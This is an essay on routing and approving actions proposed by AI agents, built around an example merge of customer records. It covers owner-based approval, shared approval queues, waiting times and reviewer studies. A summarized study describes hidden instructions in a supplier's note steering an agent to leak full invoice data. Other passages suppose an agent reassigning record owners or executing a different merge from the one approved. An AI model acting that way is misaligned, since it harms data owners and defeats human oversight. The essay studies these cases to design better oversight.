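To deter fraud, the penalty has to be more than 5.25 times the gain. For a €1,000 commission, that is more than €5,250, and losing her job would probably cost the requester more. A manager who leaves four out of five requests unread could therefore still prevent fraud, as long as he can recognize it when he looks and doesn't want the customer for his own team.

Deterrence does not prevent honest mistakes. An account manager who sincerely believes that a shared switchboard means a single customer has no reason to fear an inspection. Aghion and Tirole draw a related distinction. More checking makes people behave better when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, but it can reduce a subordinate's effort when his job is to find a good project, because his superior is more likely to overrule him.

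Deterrence is also hard to measure, because requests that people decide not to make don't appear in any log. Counting how often superiors overrule subordinates has the same problem, as Aghion and Tirole mention. If a manager never refuses anything, his staff may have learned to send him only requests he would accept.

The argument about responsibility is weaker. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on a nearby person who had little control over it. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

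One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light led operators to think a valve had closed when it was still open, and much of the blame later fell on them. A manager who approves "1,200 duplicates confirmed" is in a similar position if the message is wrong and he cannot check it.

The comparison is weaker if the manager could have refused. With a working "reject" button, he controls whether the merge happens, even if he can't tell whether the records match. If he knew he couldn't judge the list and approved it anyway, he deserves some of the blame, but less if the company sends him 200 requests a day and expects answers within minutes.

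Aghion and Tirole describe a view among legal scholars that courts should hold superiors more liable when they oversee fewer activities or subordinates, because they then have more real control. By the same reasoning, a manager who receives five requests a week should bear more responsibility for a bad approval than one who receives a thousand.

Fear of blame can also change how people work. Most of the administrators Bauer and colleagues interviewed kept a record, usually an email, of who had requested each change, so they could point to it if something went wrong. Two thought that only one person should manage access to a room, either themselves or the person who decides who may enter it, because they didn't want to be blamed for a change they hadn't made. A manager who fears blame for an agent's actions might refuse anything unfamiliar or leave it unanswered.

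A company can make the manager's responsibility fairer by asking him only about things he can judge. For the merge, it could ask him whether the account manager should be cleaning up customer records this week and whether the merge may include his own team's 300 records. The log would then show that he approved the work and his team's part in it, but did not claim to know whether the other 900 were duplicates.

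## Approval by the owner of the affected data or system

The account manager's own manager can't authorize changes to the other teams' 900 records, so the company could ask the owners of those records instead. The approver then depends on what the action affects rather than on who requested it. Two account managers with different managers would need approval from the same owners to merge the same records.

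Routing the merge this way takes four steps:

1. List every resource that the merge would change or disclose.
2. Look up who owns each one.
3. Show each owner what would happen to their part.
4. Tie each answer to that effect, so the agent can't use it for anything else.

### Who counts as the owner

A customer record can have several owners with different kinds of authority. The *business owner* decides what the data is for and who may use it. For the 900 records, that is probably the sales team responsible for each customer. The *technical administrator*, here the data team, keeps the database running. Its members can usually edit every record, but that access is for maintenance and doesn't entitle them to decide that two records describe the same customer.

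The records also describe people, such as a buyer at each customer's office. Data protection law may give the buyer some rights, such as having wrong personal details corrected, but no company would ask her to approve a database merge. A bad merge could still harm her. For example, if the agent combines the records of two branches that have separate contracts, one branch's buyer might receive the other's prices.

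Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, call someone in her position a *non-user*, meaning a person who doesn't operate the assistant but is affected by its information or actions. They reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one user and warn that permissions organized around that user can affect other people. They included only studies that described such a risk, so the review can't show how often the harm occurs.

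In practice, the business owner has to represent the customer, although their interests may differ. A sales team might welcome a shorter customer list and accept a few mix-ups that would bother its customers more. If an action would disclose personal data, the company could also ask its privacy officer.

### Ownership lookup in GitHub

Programmers already use an automatic ownership lookup. GitHub's *About code owners* describes a text file, named CODEOWNERS, that pairs locations in a project with the people or teams responsible for them. A short one might read:

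```
*             @platform-team
/customers/   @sales-data-team
```

When someone proposes a change to a file, GitHub finds the last line that matches the file's location and asks the owners on that line for a review. Both lines above match a file in the "customers" folder, but only the sales data team gets the request. If a line names two owners, either one's approval is enough. An owner's approval is required only if an administrator turns on that rule.

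Code owners must have permission to edit the project, so they could have made the change themselves. That satisfies much of the authority test, though someone who can edit a whole project may still lack the authority to approve changes to every part of it.

The list of owners needs protection too, because anyone who can edit the project can normally edit the CODEOWNERS file. GitHub uses the version of the file on the branch that the change would modify, so people can't choose who approves a proposal by rewriting the list in that same proposal. Someone could still change the list in one proposal and benefit from that change in the next, so GitHub recommends naming an owner for the CODEOWNERS file.

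The customer database might store the equivalent information in an "account holder" field on each record. If the merge agent can edit that field, it could reassign the 900 records to the account manager and then ask her to approve the merge. The company should prevent the agent from editing that field.

### Asking the owner through User-Managed Access

User-Managed Access (UMA) is a protocol that lets the owner of a resource decide whether someone else's software may use it. It extends OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account. *User-Managed Access (UMA) 2.0 Grant for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Maler, Machulak and Richer, 2017; final version January 2018) gives the example of Alice, a bank customer who controls whether her spouse and her accountant can view her accounts or make payments from them.

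If a sales team owned one of the 900 records, the procedure would go like this:

1. The agent asks the database for access to the record without presenting an access token.
2. The database works out whose record it is, obtains a reference called a *permission ticket* from an authorization server, and passes it to the agent.
3. The agent takes the ticket to the authorization server, which compares the request with conditions the owner has set.
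4. If the conditions allow the request, the server issues a token. Otherwise it can refuse, ask for more information, or reply that the owner has to decide. In that last case the agent gets a new ticket and checks back later.

The sales team can settle routine requests in advance and decide only the unusual ones. It doesn't need to be online when the agent submits a request.

Each token belongs to one combination of requester, software and owner. If three sales teams hold the 900 records, the agent needs at least three tokens. An owner may also allow only part of a request. In an example from Maler and colleagues, an application requests six permissions on an album and two photos, but the owner's conditions allow it only to view the first photo. The server can grant that permission, or it can return an error because partial access may be useless to the requester.

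UMA controls access, which can cover more than one pending action. If a sales team lets the agent edit a customer's record for the merge, the agent might also be able to change the customer's phone number until the token expires. If the server also issued a *refresh token*, the agent can renew its access without the server reassessing the owner's conditions.

### Tying the answer to the effect

A newer draft standard, *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), addresses the gap between having access and having approval for a particular action. The software that guards the database sends the agent's request to a decision service, which denies it but indicates that someone could approve it. After an approval, the software resubmits the request, and the service checks the approval against the current rules. The service can still deny the request if, for instance, the sales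 team has since withdrawn its consent.

By default, an approval is bound to the *subject* (on whose behalf the agent acts), the *resource* and the *action*, so the agent can't use an approval for one record on another. The approval is also bound to any *context* that the decision service has marked as relevant.

That default could let an agent carry out a different merge from the one approved. Suppose the resource is a pair of records, the action is "merge", and an unmarked context field specifies which contract survives. A sales team could approve a merge that keeps the Leeds contract, and the agent could then keep the London one. The builder should include the proposed final record in the part of the request that the approval covers.

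By default, an approval covers only the request that the owner saw. McGuinness also allows approvals that cover a class of future requests, and expects busy agents to rely on them. A sales team that approves one merge therefore needs to know whether its approval also covers next Sunday's merge.

The draft doesn't specify who should approve an action. Its example sends the request to a manager, and each company decides how approvers find and answer requests. The draft can preserve a sales team's answer accurately, but the company still has to send the request to the right team.

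### Customer Lockbox

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets business customers approve or reject a Microsoft engineer's request to look at their emails or files to fix a fault. Like the merge agent, the engineer is doing work that affects someone else's data.

According to Microsoft, the engineer's request goes first to a Microsoft support manager, who can't give the final approval, and then to approvers whom only the customer's own administrators can appoint. The approvers have 12 hours to answer. If one of them agrees, the engineer gets access for at most four hours, and Microsoft logs what the engineer does.

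The approver may not know much about the work. The engineer's request includes the customer's name, a support request number, the service involved, a start time and the estimated length of access. Microsoft doesn't list the mailboxes to be opened or the planned repair among these details. An approver who wants to know more can contact Microsoft Support and quote the request number.

The version for Azure gives the approver more information by letting her open the original support ticket and read the history of the problem. The equivalent for the merge would be to show each sales team the account manager's original instruction beside the proposed changes. In the Azure version, the choice of approver also depends on the scope of the request. A request about resources in one subscription (roughly, one billing account) goes to that subscription's owners or appointed approvers, while a request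 about the whole organization's directory goes to its global administrators.

In Lockbox, an administrator decides whether the engineer may open an employee's mailbox. The employee and the people who wrote to her have no part in that decision, even though their data is involved.

### What familiarity adds to a review

The best argument for asking owners to approve an action is that they know the data or system it would change. Research on *code review*, in which programmers check one another's changes, gives this some support. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) analyzed about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects.

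The researchers first asked seven developers to rate 145 comments on their own changes. They then labeled another 844 comments themselves and trained a classifier to sort the rest into "useful" and "not useful". The classifier relied heavily on whether the programmer later changed code within a line of the comment, and in testing it misclassified about one comment in six. The table gives the range across the five projects.

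| Reviewer | Share of comments classified as useful |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the file for the first time | 32–37% |
| Had reviewed the file before | 65–71% |
| Had never changed the file | 60–67% |
| Had changed the file before | 63–74% |
| On the same team as the author | 62.5–68.0% |
| On a different team | 63.7–69.4% |

Familiarity with the file made the largest difference. The share of useful comments rose over roughly a reviewer's first five reviews of a file and then leveled off at 70–80%. Being on the author's team, which meant working under the same manager, made almost no difference. On this evidence, a company looking for someone who can judge the 900 records should start with people who have worked on them, even if they have never met the account manager.

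But Bosu and colleagues measured how useful comments were to the author, not how many bad changes reviewers stopped. Most comments didn't concern functional defects. The researchers counted questions asked to understand the code as not useful because they didn't improve it. First-time reviewers may ask more of these questions, which would lower their score. An approver who doesn't understand a pending action should ask questions, so part of the gap may reflect behavior a company would want.

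Bird and colleagues studied ownership and software defects more directly in *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011). They found that components of Windows Vista and Windows 7 tended to have more failures when they had more minor contributors, defined as people who had each made less than 5% of the changes. The account manager would be a minor contributor to other teams' records, so this is some reason for caution. But the study looked at who wrote the code, not who approved it, and difficult components might both attract more contributors and fail more often.

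Neither study shows that owners understand why someone wants a change. Microsoft's reviewers could ask the author in the same tool, but a sales team may see only a list prepared by an agent. The team might know that the Leeds and London branches have separate contracts and reject that pair. If it also knew that the account manager only wanted to avoid sending two brochures to one address, it could suggest filtering the mailing list, which wouldn't change any customer records.

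Owners may also benefit less from knowing their data or system when a request is large. Bosu and colleagues found that the more files a change contained, the smaller the share of its comments that were useful. A sales team would probably judge its own 200 records better if the other 1,000 weren't on the list.

### The security industry's advice

NHI Management Group's *Who should approve just-in-time access requests for agents?* recommends that the tool's owner approve requests to use a tool and the data's steward approve requests for data. The person operating the agent should not be the default approver. The group reasons that approvers should be able to judge the privilege they are granting. If the wrong person approves, the agent may get too much access, and the person who bears the risk may never hear of it. The group also warns against letting general on-call staff approve access to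 sensitive data, because they lack the business context.

The group doesn't test this advice either. It cites its own finding that 97% of *non-human identities* (accounts used by software) have excessive privileges. That finding would be a good reason to limit what agents can reach, but it doesn't show that resource owners make better approval decisions than anyone else.

NHI Management Group also acknowledges that its advice adds work, can delay urgent repairs, and does not work where ownership is unclear. For low-risk requests, it accepts a delegated approver working within set limits.

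The merge falls into both of the group's categories, because it uses a powerful tool on sensitive data. The data team could approve the use of the merge tool, and the sales teams could approve the changes to their customers' records. If the company treated the merge only as a tool request, people who know the database but not the customers would decide what happened to the 900 records.

### Missing and outdated ownership records

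A small mistake in an ownership list can remove an approval check. GitHub skips any line of CODEOWNERS that contains a syntax error. If a line names a team that doesn't exist or lacks access, GitHub assigns no owner. It ignores the whole file if the file reaches 3 MB. GitHub displays syntax errors, but someone has to open the file to see them. If a file has no owner, anyone with permission to edit the project can approve changes to it.

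Suppose 60 of the 900 records have an empty "account holder" field. If the company treated them as GitHub treats files with no owner, anyone who could edit those records could approve the merge. It would be safer to leave the 60 records out of the merge, or to send them to a default owner, such as the head of sales, for approval.

An ownership list can also go out of date, which is harder to notice than an empty entry because the lookup still returns a name. A salesperson who has handed over 40 customers might still receive the request to approve a merge. She might remember those customers well and approve it, unaware that her successor had signed a new contract with one of them.

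McGuinness has the software check ownership again when it submits a request. If an item's ownership has changed materially since the agent looked it up, the software must reject the item, correct it or send it for further review. This would catch a recent handover only if someone had recorded it.

Correcting the list of owners may not help a request that is already waiting. In the Azure version of Lockbox, once Microsoft has started processing a request, it doesn't recognize approvers the customer appoints later for that request. If the merge software worked the same way and the only listed owner had left the company, someone would have to appoint a new owner and submit the request again.

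### Pairs that belong to two teams

A merge joins records, and the two halves of a pair may have different owners. Suppose the 1,200 records form 600 pairs, divided as follows:

| Who holds the two records | Pairs | Her records | Other teams' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hers | 120 | 240 | 0 |
| One hers, one another team's | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both other teams' | 420 | 0 | 840 |
| Total | 600 | 300 | 900 |

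If the other teams refuse, the account manager can still merge 120 pairs, but 60 of her own 300 records have to stay as they are because her permission doesn't cover the records they would be merged with.

The software therefore needs to collect approval for pairs instead of single records. McGuinness lets one request contain many items, each with its own outcome, and labels the whole request "partial" if the outcomes differ. That works for the merge if each item is a pair. If each item were one record, the software might collect a yes for the Leeds branch and a no for the London branch, and it could not sensibly act on both.

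Many of the 420 pairs may also involve two teams. Whether both must agree then depends on the company's rule for actions with several owners.

### Harm in another system

The owner of the changed data may not know what else depends on it. Suppose an agent proposes merging two customer records, which would delete one of the two customer numbers. The sales team, which owns the records, correctly confirms that both describe the same customer, and the data team correctly confirms that the database can perform the merge. The next invoice run then fails because the billing system finds each contract by customer number and can't find the deleted number. Nobody asked the billing team, because the merge didn't change anything in its system.

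GitHub's code owners feature can miss affected teams in the same way. It requests reviews from the owners of the files that a pull request modifies. If another team's program relies on one of those files, that team isn't asked unless someone has listed it as an owner.

Customer Lockbox deliberately excludes some incidental access to customer data. Microsoft gives the example of a network team that records traffic while investigating a fault and captures some customer data. The customer gets no approval request because the engineers didn't set out to access the data. Microsoft says such incidents rarely expose much customer data.

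To find the billing team, the company needs a list of the systems that read the customer database. Let $R$ be the resources that the action changes and $D(R)$ the resources that depend on them. The people with a stake in the action are then the owners of

$$R \cup D(R)$$

$D(R)$ can grow quickly, since many systems may read customer records. If every owner could block the merge, hardly any merge would go ahead. The company could instead ask the owners of $R$ for approval, notify the owners of $D(R)$, and give them a day to object. The billing team could then ask the agent to keep the old numbers as aliases. But the company can't notify the owner of a spreadsheet that isn't on the list, even if someone in finance relies on it every month.

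### Owners with nothing to gain

A resource owner may refuse a good request because the benefit goes to someone else. Let $p$ be the chance that a merge goes wrong, $L$ the loss to the team that owns the records, $b$ that team's own benefit and $B$ the benefit to the company as a whole. If the loss falls only on that team and it cares only about its own results, it refuses a merge that would help the company whenever

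$$b < pL < B$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging one team's share of the 900 records would save the company €2,000, all of it in the account manager's budget. The merge also has a 1% chance of costing the owning team €20,000 in lost business. The expected loss is €200, so the company should go ahead. But the owning team would bear that loss and gain nothing, so it refuses.

This prediction follows from the incentives and doesn't show how often owners refuse sound requests. Some owners will approve a colleague's request out of goodwill.

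Customer Lockbox avoids much of the problem because, as Microsoft points out, a customer who refuses the engineer's request may be left with the fault unfixed. In the merge, the owning team loses nothing by refusing. The account manager could change that by offering the team a cleaned-up version of its own list, if that were worth more than €200 to the team.

The company could also let her appeal to a head of sales who answers for all the teams' results. For this to work, owners should give a reason when they refuse. The head of sales shouldn't overrule a fact, such as "These two branches have separate contracts," but can weigh a preference, such as "We don't want anyone touching our customers this quarter," against the savings.

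Owners can also approve too readily when the loss falls on people outside the company. If a sales team gains from a tidier list while its customers have to sort out the wrong invoices, $b$ is positive and the team's own $L$ is small. The buyer at the Leeds branch doesn't know anyone has made a request, so she can't appeal to the head of sales.

### Waiting for the owners

Data owners have other work and may not understand an agent's request. Microsoft warns customers of Power Platform, its tools for building business apps, that waiting for their approval under Lockbox can delay support or prolong an outage. Customers have four days to respond, as in the Azure version of Lockbox.

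Delays add up when an action needs several owners. Suppose three teams hold the 900 records and each has an 80% chance of answering within a day, independently of the others. The chance that all three answer in time is

$$0.8^3 = 0.512$$

The account manager would get all her answers by the next day only about half the time. An owner's silence should count as a refusal, as it does in Lockbox, because a merge can't be undone if the owner objects later.

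McGuinness lets the agent store its reference to the request for days, and another copy of the agent can pick up the request later. A long wait makes the final check before the merge more important.

Microsoft doesn't use Lockbox in emergencies, when it has to act urgently to restore a service or prevent the loss of customer data. The account manager's deadline isn't that kind of emergency. If two of the three teams haven't answered by the day of the mailing, she can send it with the duplicates still in the list, and a few customers will get two brochures.

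## Approval by a shared queue

If the only person who can approve the merge is on holiday, the account manager has to wait. An approval queue avoids this by offering the request to a group. For example, the company could set up a four-person data-quality desk and let any member decide.

A shared queue only distributes requests. The company still has to decide who belongs to the group that reviews them and what its members may approve.

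### How a request reaches one person

The company first has to decide who can see a waiting request, because the request may disclose data. If a request includes a list of 1,200 customers and their phone numbers, everyone who can open the request can read the list. The queue could show only a summary until a member takes the request.

Members can then *claim* requests, or the software can *assign* them. Trengo's customer messaging software uses claiming. In Trengo's *Try-out AI Agent in Supervised Mode*, the agent drafts a reply or proposes an action, such as closing the customer's ticket, and a team member must approve it. If nobody owns the ticket yet, the proposal goes into the "New" queue. Whoever clicks "Edit" or "Send" becomes the ticket's owner, and the reply goes out under that person's name.

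Clicking "Send" on an unclaimed ticket therefore both claims it and approves the reply, perhaps while a colleague is still checking the draft. That may be acceptable for a reply about opening hours. For the merge, a member should have to claim the request before judging it, so that a colleague can't approve it in the meantime. Trengo also limits the mode to 30 days unless the customer asks for more, because it is meant as a trial before the agent works alone.

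UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, supports both methods. According to UiPath's *Escalations*, a builder can route an agent's request in several ways:

- to one named user
- to every member of a group, any of whom can claim it
- to the group member with the fewest pending tasks
- to each group member in rotation
- to someone the agent chooses, based on the builder's description of who should receive it

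In the last case, the software checks the agent's choice against the company directory. If it finds no valid recipient, it creates the task without assigning it to anyone. The directory check can confirm that a person exists, but not that they have authority over the customer records. Release notes dated 21 August list the three group methods and the agent's choice as new (UiPath, 2026).

ServiceNow has a workflow step in which one person, instead of a shared queue, reviews the agent's work when the agent runs in supervised mode. *Use an AI agent action* calls this person the *support user*. The workflow pauses until the support user responds. A builder can have the workflow's data determine the support user, so the reviewer can vary between runs, but each run has only one. Everyone then knows who has to answer, but the workflow may stall if that person is ill.

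When a group shares an approval queue, the log should name the member who made the decision. If the log entry is only "Approved by the data-quality desk", any of the desk's four members could claim that another member approved the action. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the reason and the time.

UiPath also lets an agent store a person's answer to a request and reuse it in comparable cases without asking again. When a group shares the queue, the agent could then apply a lenient member's approval to later requests that a stricter colleague would have refused. The log for those later actions should record the original decision and who made it.

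### The membership rule

Joining a queue doesn't by itself give anyone authority over the records. The records that the merge would change, $R$, still have to lie within the approver's authority, and since any eligible member might take the request, this has to hold for all of them:

$$R \subseteq A_m \quad \text{for every } m \in M \setminus \{u\}$$

Here $M$ is the group, $u$ is the requester and $A_m$ is the set of records over which member $m$ has authority.

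Suppose three members of the desk may approve changes to any customer record, but the fourth, a new employee, may approve changes only to records in one region. Whether the merge gets a valid approval then depends on who takes it from the queue. The company could offer the merge only to the three with full authority, or the sales teams could delegate that authority to all four.

ServiceNow tells builders to choose a support user who meets the agent's security criteria. If the agent runs with a person's own permissions, the support user must have the roles needed to run it. That is a useful minimum, but someone allowed to run the merge agent may still not be allowed to approve changes to another team's records.

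The formula excludes the requester because she may belong to the group. If the account manager is on the data-quality desk, she could otherwise claim the task of approving her own merge. UiPath's description of group routing includes no rule against this, so a builder should test for one before relying on it.

The software should check for self-approval both when a member claims a request and when they answer it, because a colleague might claim the merge and then pass it to the account manager. If the software assigns requests in rotation, it has to skip her turn. On a desk of two, that leaves only one eligible approver, so nobody can cover when that person is absent.

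The account manager may also be able to choose her approver. If members choose which requests they review, she can ask a friend on the desk to take hers. Automatic assignment makes this harder, unless she can withdraw and resubmit the request until it reaches her friend.

### How long requests wait

A shared queue can shorten waits because no approver sits idle while a request waits for another approver. How much it shortens them depends on how busy the approvers are.

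As an invented example, suppose that four approvers each receive 5 requests an hour and take 10 minutes on average to decide one, so each can decide 6 an hour. The calculation uses the usual queueing assumptions: requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, decision times vary randomly (many are short and a few are long), and approvers take requests in order of arrival, starting the next as soon as they are free.

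If each approver has a separate list, with arrival rate $\lambda = 5$ and decision rate $\mu = 6$, the average wait before someone starts on a request is

$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu-\lambda)} = \frac{5}{6 \times 1} \approx 0.83 \text{ hours} = 50 \text{ minutes}$$

For a single queue with $c$ approvers, the *Erlang C* formula gives the chance $P$ that a new request finds everyone busy. With $\lambda$ now the total arrival rate and $a = \lambda/\mu$,

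$$P = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}, \qquad W = \frac{P}{c\mu-\lambda}$$

With four approvers and 20 requests an hour, $P$ is about 0.66. Dividing $P$ by $24 - 20 = 4$ gives an average wait of 0.16 hours, or about 10 minutes. Pooling cuts the wait from 50 minutes to about 10 without anyone working faster.

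But members of a shared queue may work more slowly. Someone who has never dealt with the account manager may first have to find out what she wanted and which teams hold the records. The table shows how much that extra time matters.

| Arrangement | Minutes per decision | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate lists | 10 | 50 minutes |
| One shared queue | 10 | 10 minutes |
| One shared queue | 11 | 27 minutes |
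| One shared queue | 11.4 | 51 minutes |
| One shared queue | 11.54 (5.2 decisions an hour) | 69 minutes |
| One shared queue | 12 | Grows without limit |

An extra minute and a half per decision makes the shared queue slower than the separate lists. Approvers have some room to catch up after a rush when decisions take 10 minutes and they are busy 83% of the time, but almost none when decisions take 11.54 minutes and they are busy 96% of the time. At this point, the wait is very sensitive to decision time, and would fall from 69 minutes to 63 if decisions took exactly 11.5 minutes.

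Absence has a similar effect. If one of the four approvers goes on holiday, the other three can decide 18 requests an hour while 20 arrive, so the backlog grows by two an hour. If each approver had a separate list, all of the absent person's requests would wait until she returned.

None of this matters much if decisions are quick. If an approver did nothing but handle her own list of 5 requests an hour, at 40 seconds per decision, each request would wait about two seconds on average before she started on it. But approvers have other work and look at the queue only now and then. A company whose requests wait four hours should check whether its approvers are overloaded or just haven't looked at the queue.

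### Shared and separate queues in a hospital

Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, studied a hospital emergency department in northern California that stopped using a shared queue. Until August 2008, patients in the main area waited in one queue, and a nurse assigned each one to a doctor only when a bed became free. After that, the nurse assigned the doctor as soon as she had assessed the patient. Doctors could see their own patients in the waiting room, and each had a set of beds to manage.

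The researchers compared the change in the main area with that in an area for milder cases, where the system stayed the same. The published version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (2015) reports that separate queues reduced the average stay by 17% and the average wait by 9%, or by 39 minutes and four minutes for a patient of medium severity. The 2013 draft put the reduction in the stay at 10%, so the size of the effect depends on the analysis.

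Interviews and observations suggested that doctors managed patients more actively once they had their own patients and beds. Song and colleagues also describe an incentive to slow down under the old system. Doctors received no new patients in the last two hours of a shift, so one who slowed down shortly before then could leave people in the waiting room for somebody else. Under the new system, those patients were already assigned to a particular doctor. Similarly, an approver who sees a difficult merge in a shared queue near the end of the day can leave it for whoever looks first the next morning.

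The study doesn't refute the Erlang C calculation, because the hospital's shared queue didn't send the next patient to the first free doctor. The nurse assigned doctors in strict rotation under both systems. Also, most of the time savings came after patients had left the waiting room. Doctors can shorten a stay by following up on a scan or freeing a bed, but an approver who only has to read and answer a request has less to gain from managing the work.

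### Members who choose the easy requests

People who choose from a shared list may leave the hard tasks to others. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Kouchaki and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 90,000 visits to an emergency department where doctors picked their next patient from a shared queue. Each additional patient already in a doctor's care raised the odds of choosing an easier case by 18%, so four more would nearly double them.

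The published version of *Task Selection and Workload*, based on six years of data, reports that doctors who favored easier cases seemed to get through more patients per shift, but got through less work after adjustment for case complexity. Easier cases were also associated with less learning.

One reason to be careful with this paper is that it has an entry on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors can report who collected the data for their joint papers and say whether they decided to retract them. But other researchers have found similar behavior among radiologists. *As patients wait for imaging results* (Morrissette, 2023) describes their study of 115 radiologists who worked from home and chose scans from a shared pool. Across 2.1 million scans from 62 hospitals, the radiologists tended to take lower-priority scans that paid well for the effort while higher-priority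 ones waited.

The "expedited" class had the highest share of delayed scans. It included scans for patients waiting to go home whose beds someone else needed. The radiologists didn't appear to neglect medically urgent scans. In an approval queue, the merge could be delayed as the expedited scans were, because it is tedious to check and matters mainly to the account manager.

Approvers can also get through a hard request quickly by approving it unread, a shortcut that doctors and radiologists mostly lack. A company that rewards queue members for the number of requests they close would encourage this.

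Assigning requests prevents members from leaving hard ones to colleagues, but not from putting them off. *Discretionary Task Ordering* analyzed 2.4 million radiological diagnoses by doctors who each had their own queue. The doctors moved quick tasks and similar tasks forward, which made them less productive overall. Morrissette reports that one of the researchers who studied the shared pool suggested hiding attractive routine scans when other scans were close to their deadlines. An approval queue could do this by showing each member only the oldest request they are eligible to decide.

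### What an outside approver needs to see

A member of the queue usually didn't make the request and may never have spoken to the person who did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a person needs to know. Its 80 participants reviewed an agent's proposed actions and made 960 decisions in total. Half of the proposed actions would have broken the requester's instructions.

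In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer can spot the problem only if they know what the user allowed and how the agent made the file.

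Each participant used one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55%) | 110 of 120 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 52 of 120 (43%) | 108 of 120 | 23 seconds |
| Also what the requester had allowed, and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 (33%) | 105 of 120 | 39 seconds |
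| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect of the steps | 29 of 120 (24%) | 103 of 120 | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The first two screens didn't show what the requester had allowed, so some of the bad approvals there were due to missing information rather than carelessness. The third screen added both the requester's limits and the history, so the experiment can't show how much each helped.

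The evidence that rearranging the facts helps is weaker. After adjustment, the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the third, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With each screen, reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several linked steps.

Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media, and only 20 people used each screen. Real approvers see far fewer bad requests than these volunteers did and may be less alert, particularly after many prompts. No one in the study judged their own requests, so it can't show whether an outsider does better or worse than the requester.

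AWS's guidance says a review request should include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the execution history. The requester's original instruction could be added to that list, although it might already appear in the history. The agent's reasoning is a poor substitute for a record of what the agent did. Hossain and colleagues took the facts on their screens from recorded events, never from the agent's own account.

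Suppose the account manager told the agent to merge only records with matching tax numbers, but the agent matched some by switchboard number instead. A member of the data-quality desk would need to see her exact instruction, the rule the agent used for each pair, and which teams hold the records. If the member saw only "Merge 1,200 duplicates", they would have no reason to suspect that the agent had ignored her instruction.

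Preparing this information once for everybody would also help with the waiting times, because each approver wouldn't have to search for it.

### Specialist and general queues

A company can run one queue for all agent requests or separate queues for different kinds of request. Applied Labs' *Routing and Assignment* describes separate queues in customer support, where a few people who handle fundraising questions form a group and the software sends that topic only to them. A company could form similar groups for agent requests involving customer data, payments and access rights, and train each group to review its own kind.

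Specialists get more practice than people on a general queue. If a company has 40 large merges a year, 20 people taking them in rotation would review two each, while four specialists would review ten each. In Bosu and colleagues' study of code review at Microsoft, reviewers' comments became more useful over roughly their first five reviews of a file, and nobody on the general queue would do that many reviews in a year.

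Splitting approvers into smaller specialist groups makes each group less able to absorb a rush. If the four approvers in the earlier calculation split into two specialist pairs, each pair receiving 10 requests an hour, the average wait rises from 10 minutes to 23. But if approvers in the general queue take 11 minutes per decision because they are less familiar with the requests, the average wait there is 27 minutes, longer than with the specialist pairs. Song and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that combining customers with different needs can reduce the benefit of pooling.

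Separate queues help only if different people handle them. AuntMinnie's *Unified radiology worklist smooths after-hours workflow* reports on a Philadelphia health system where the same after-hours doctors worked from separate lists of X-rays. Merging the lists improved turnaround by nearly 20%, because the doctors no longer had to switch between lists and could see low-priority X-rays they might otherwise have left. A company with two approvers would probably do better with one queue than with five specialist queues that both have to check.

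These studies measured speed, not how many bad decisions specialists prevent. A trained merge reviewer would plausibly know that two branches can share a switchboard number, but she wouldn't know whether the Leeds and London branches have separate contracts. She needs a way to ask the sales team before she decides. Her training also gives her no authority over the team's records.

### Requests that nobody takes

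When four people can see a waiting request, each may assume that a colleague will deal with it. Psychologists call the tendency to put less effort into work shared with many others *social loafing*. Song and colleagues offer it as one explanation for the end-of-shift behavior in the emergency department.

Adding members to a queue can therefore make an answer less likely. Suppose each of $n$ members independently has a chance $q$ of taking a request before it expires. The chance that nobody does is

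$$(1-q)^n$$

In a hypothetical example, a single named approver answers 80% of requests in time and leaves 20% unanswered. If eight people share the queue and each has a 15% chance of taking a given request, $0.85^8$, or about 27%, go unanswered. If each person's chance rises to 20%, about 17% go unanswered, which is better than the single approver.

A company can keep the group of approvers and still make one person responsible. The software could assign the merge to one member as soon as it arrives and offer it to the others only if that member hasn't responded within an hour. The company could also assign someone to check daily for requests close to their deadline. AWS recommends monitoring the number of waiting requests, but the total doesn't show whether one merge has been waiting much longer than the rest, so the age of the oldest request is also worth tracking.

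The builder also has to decide what happens if nobody responds in time. In Nintex, another workflow product, a task sent to several people can then go to a further recipient or end with an automatic outcome, according to Nintex's *Assign a task to multiple users*. If a builder made that outcome "approve", the merge would go ahead without review. AWS suggests a secondary reviewer or a safe default. For an irreversible merge, the safe default is to refuse. The account manager should be told that the request expired, so that she doesn't think someone examined the records and found them wrong.

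## Requiring several approvers and writing the routing rule

The merge affects several teams' records, so one person's approval may not be enough. If the company asks several approvers, it has to decide how to combine their answers. An *all-of rule* requires every named approver to agree, while an *any-of rule* requires only one.

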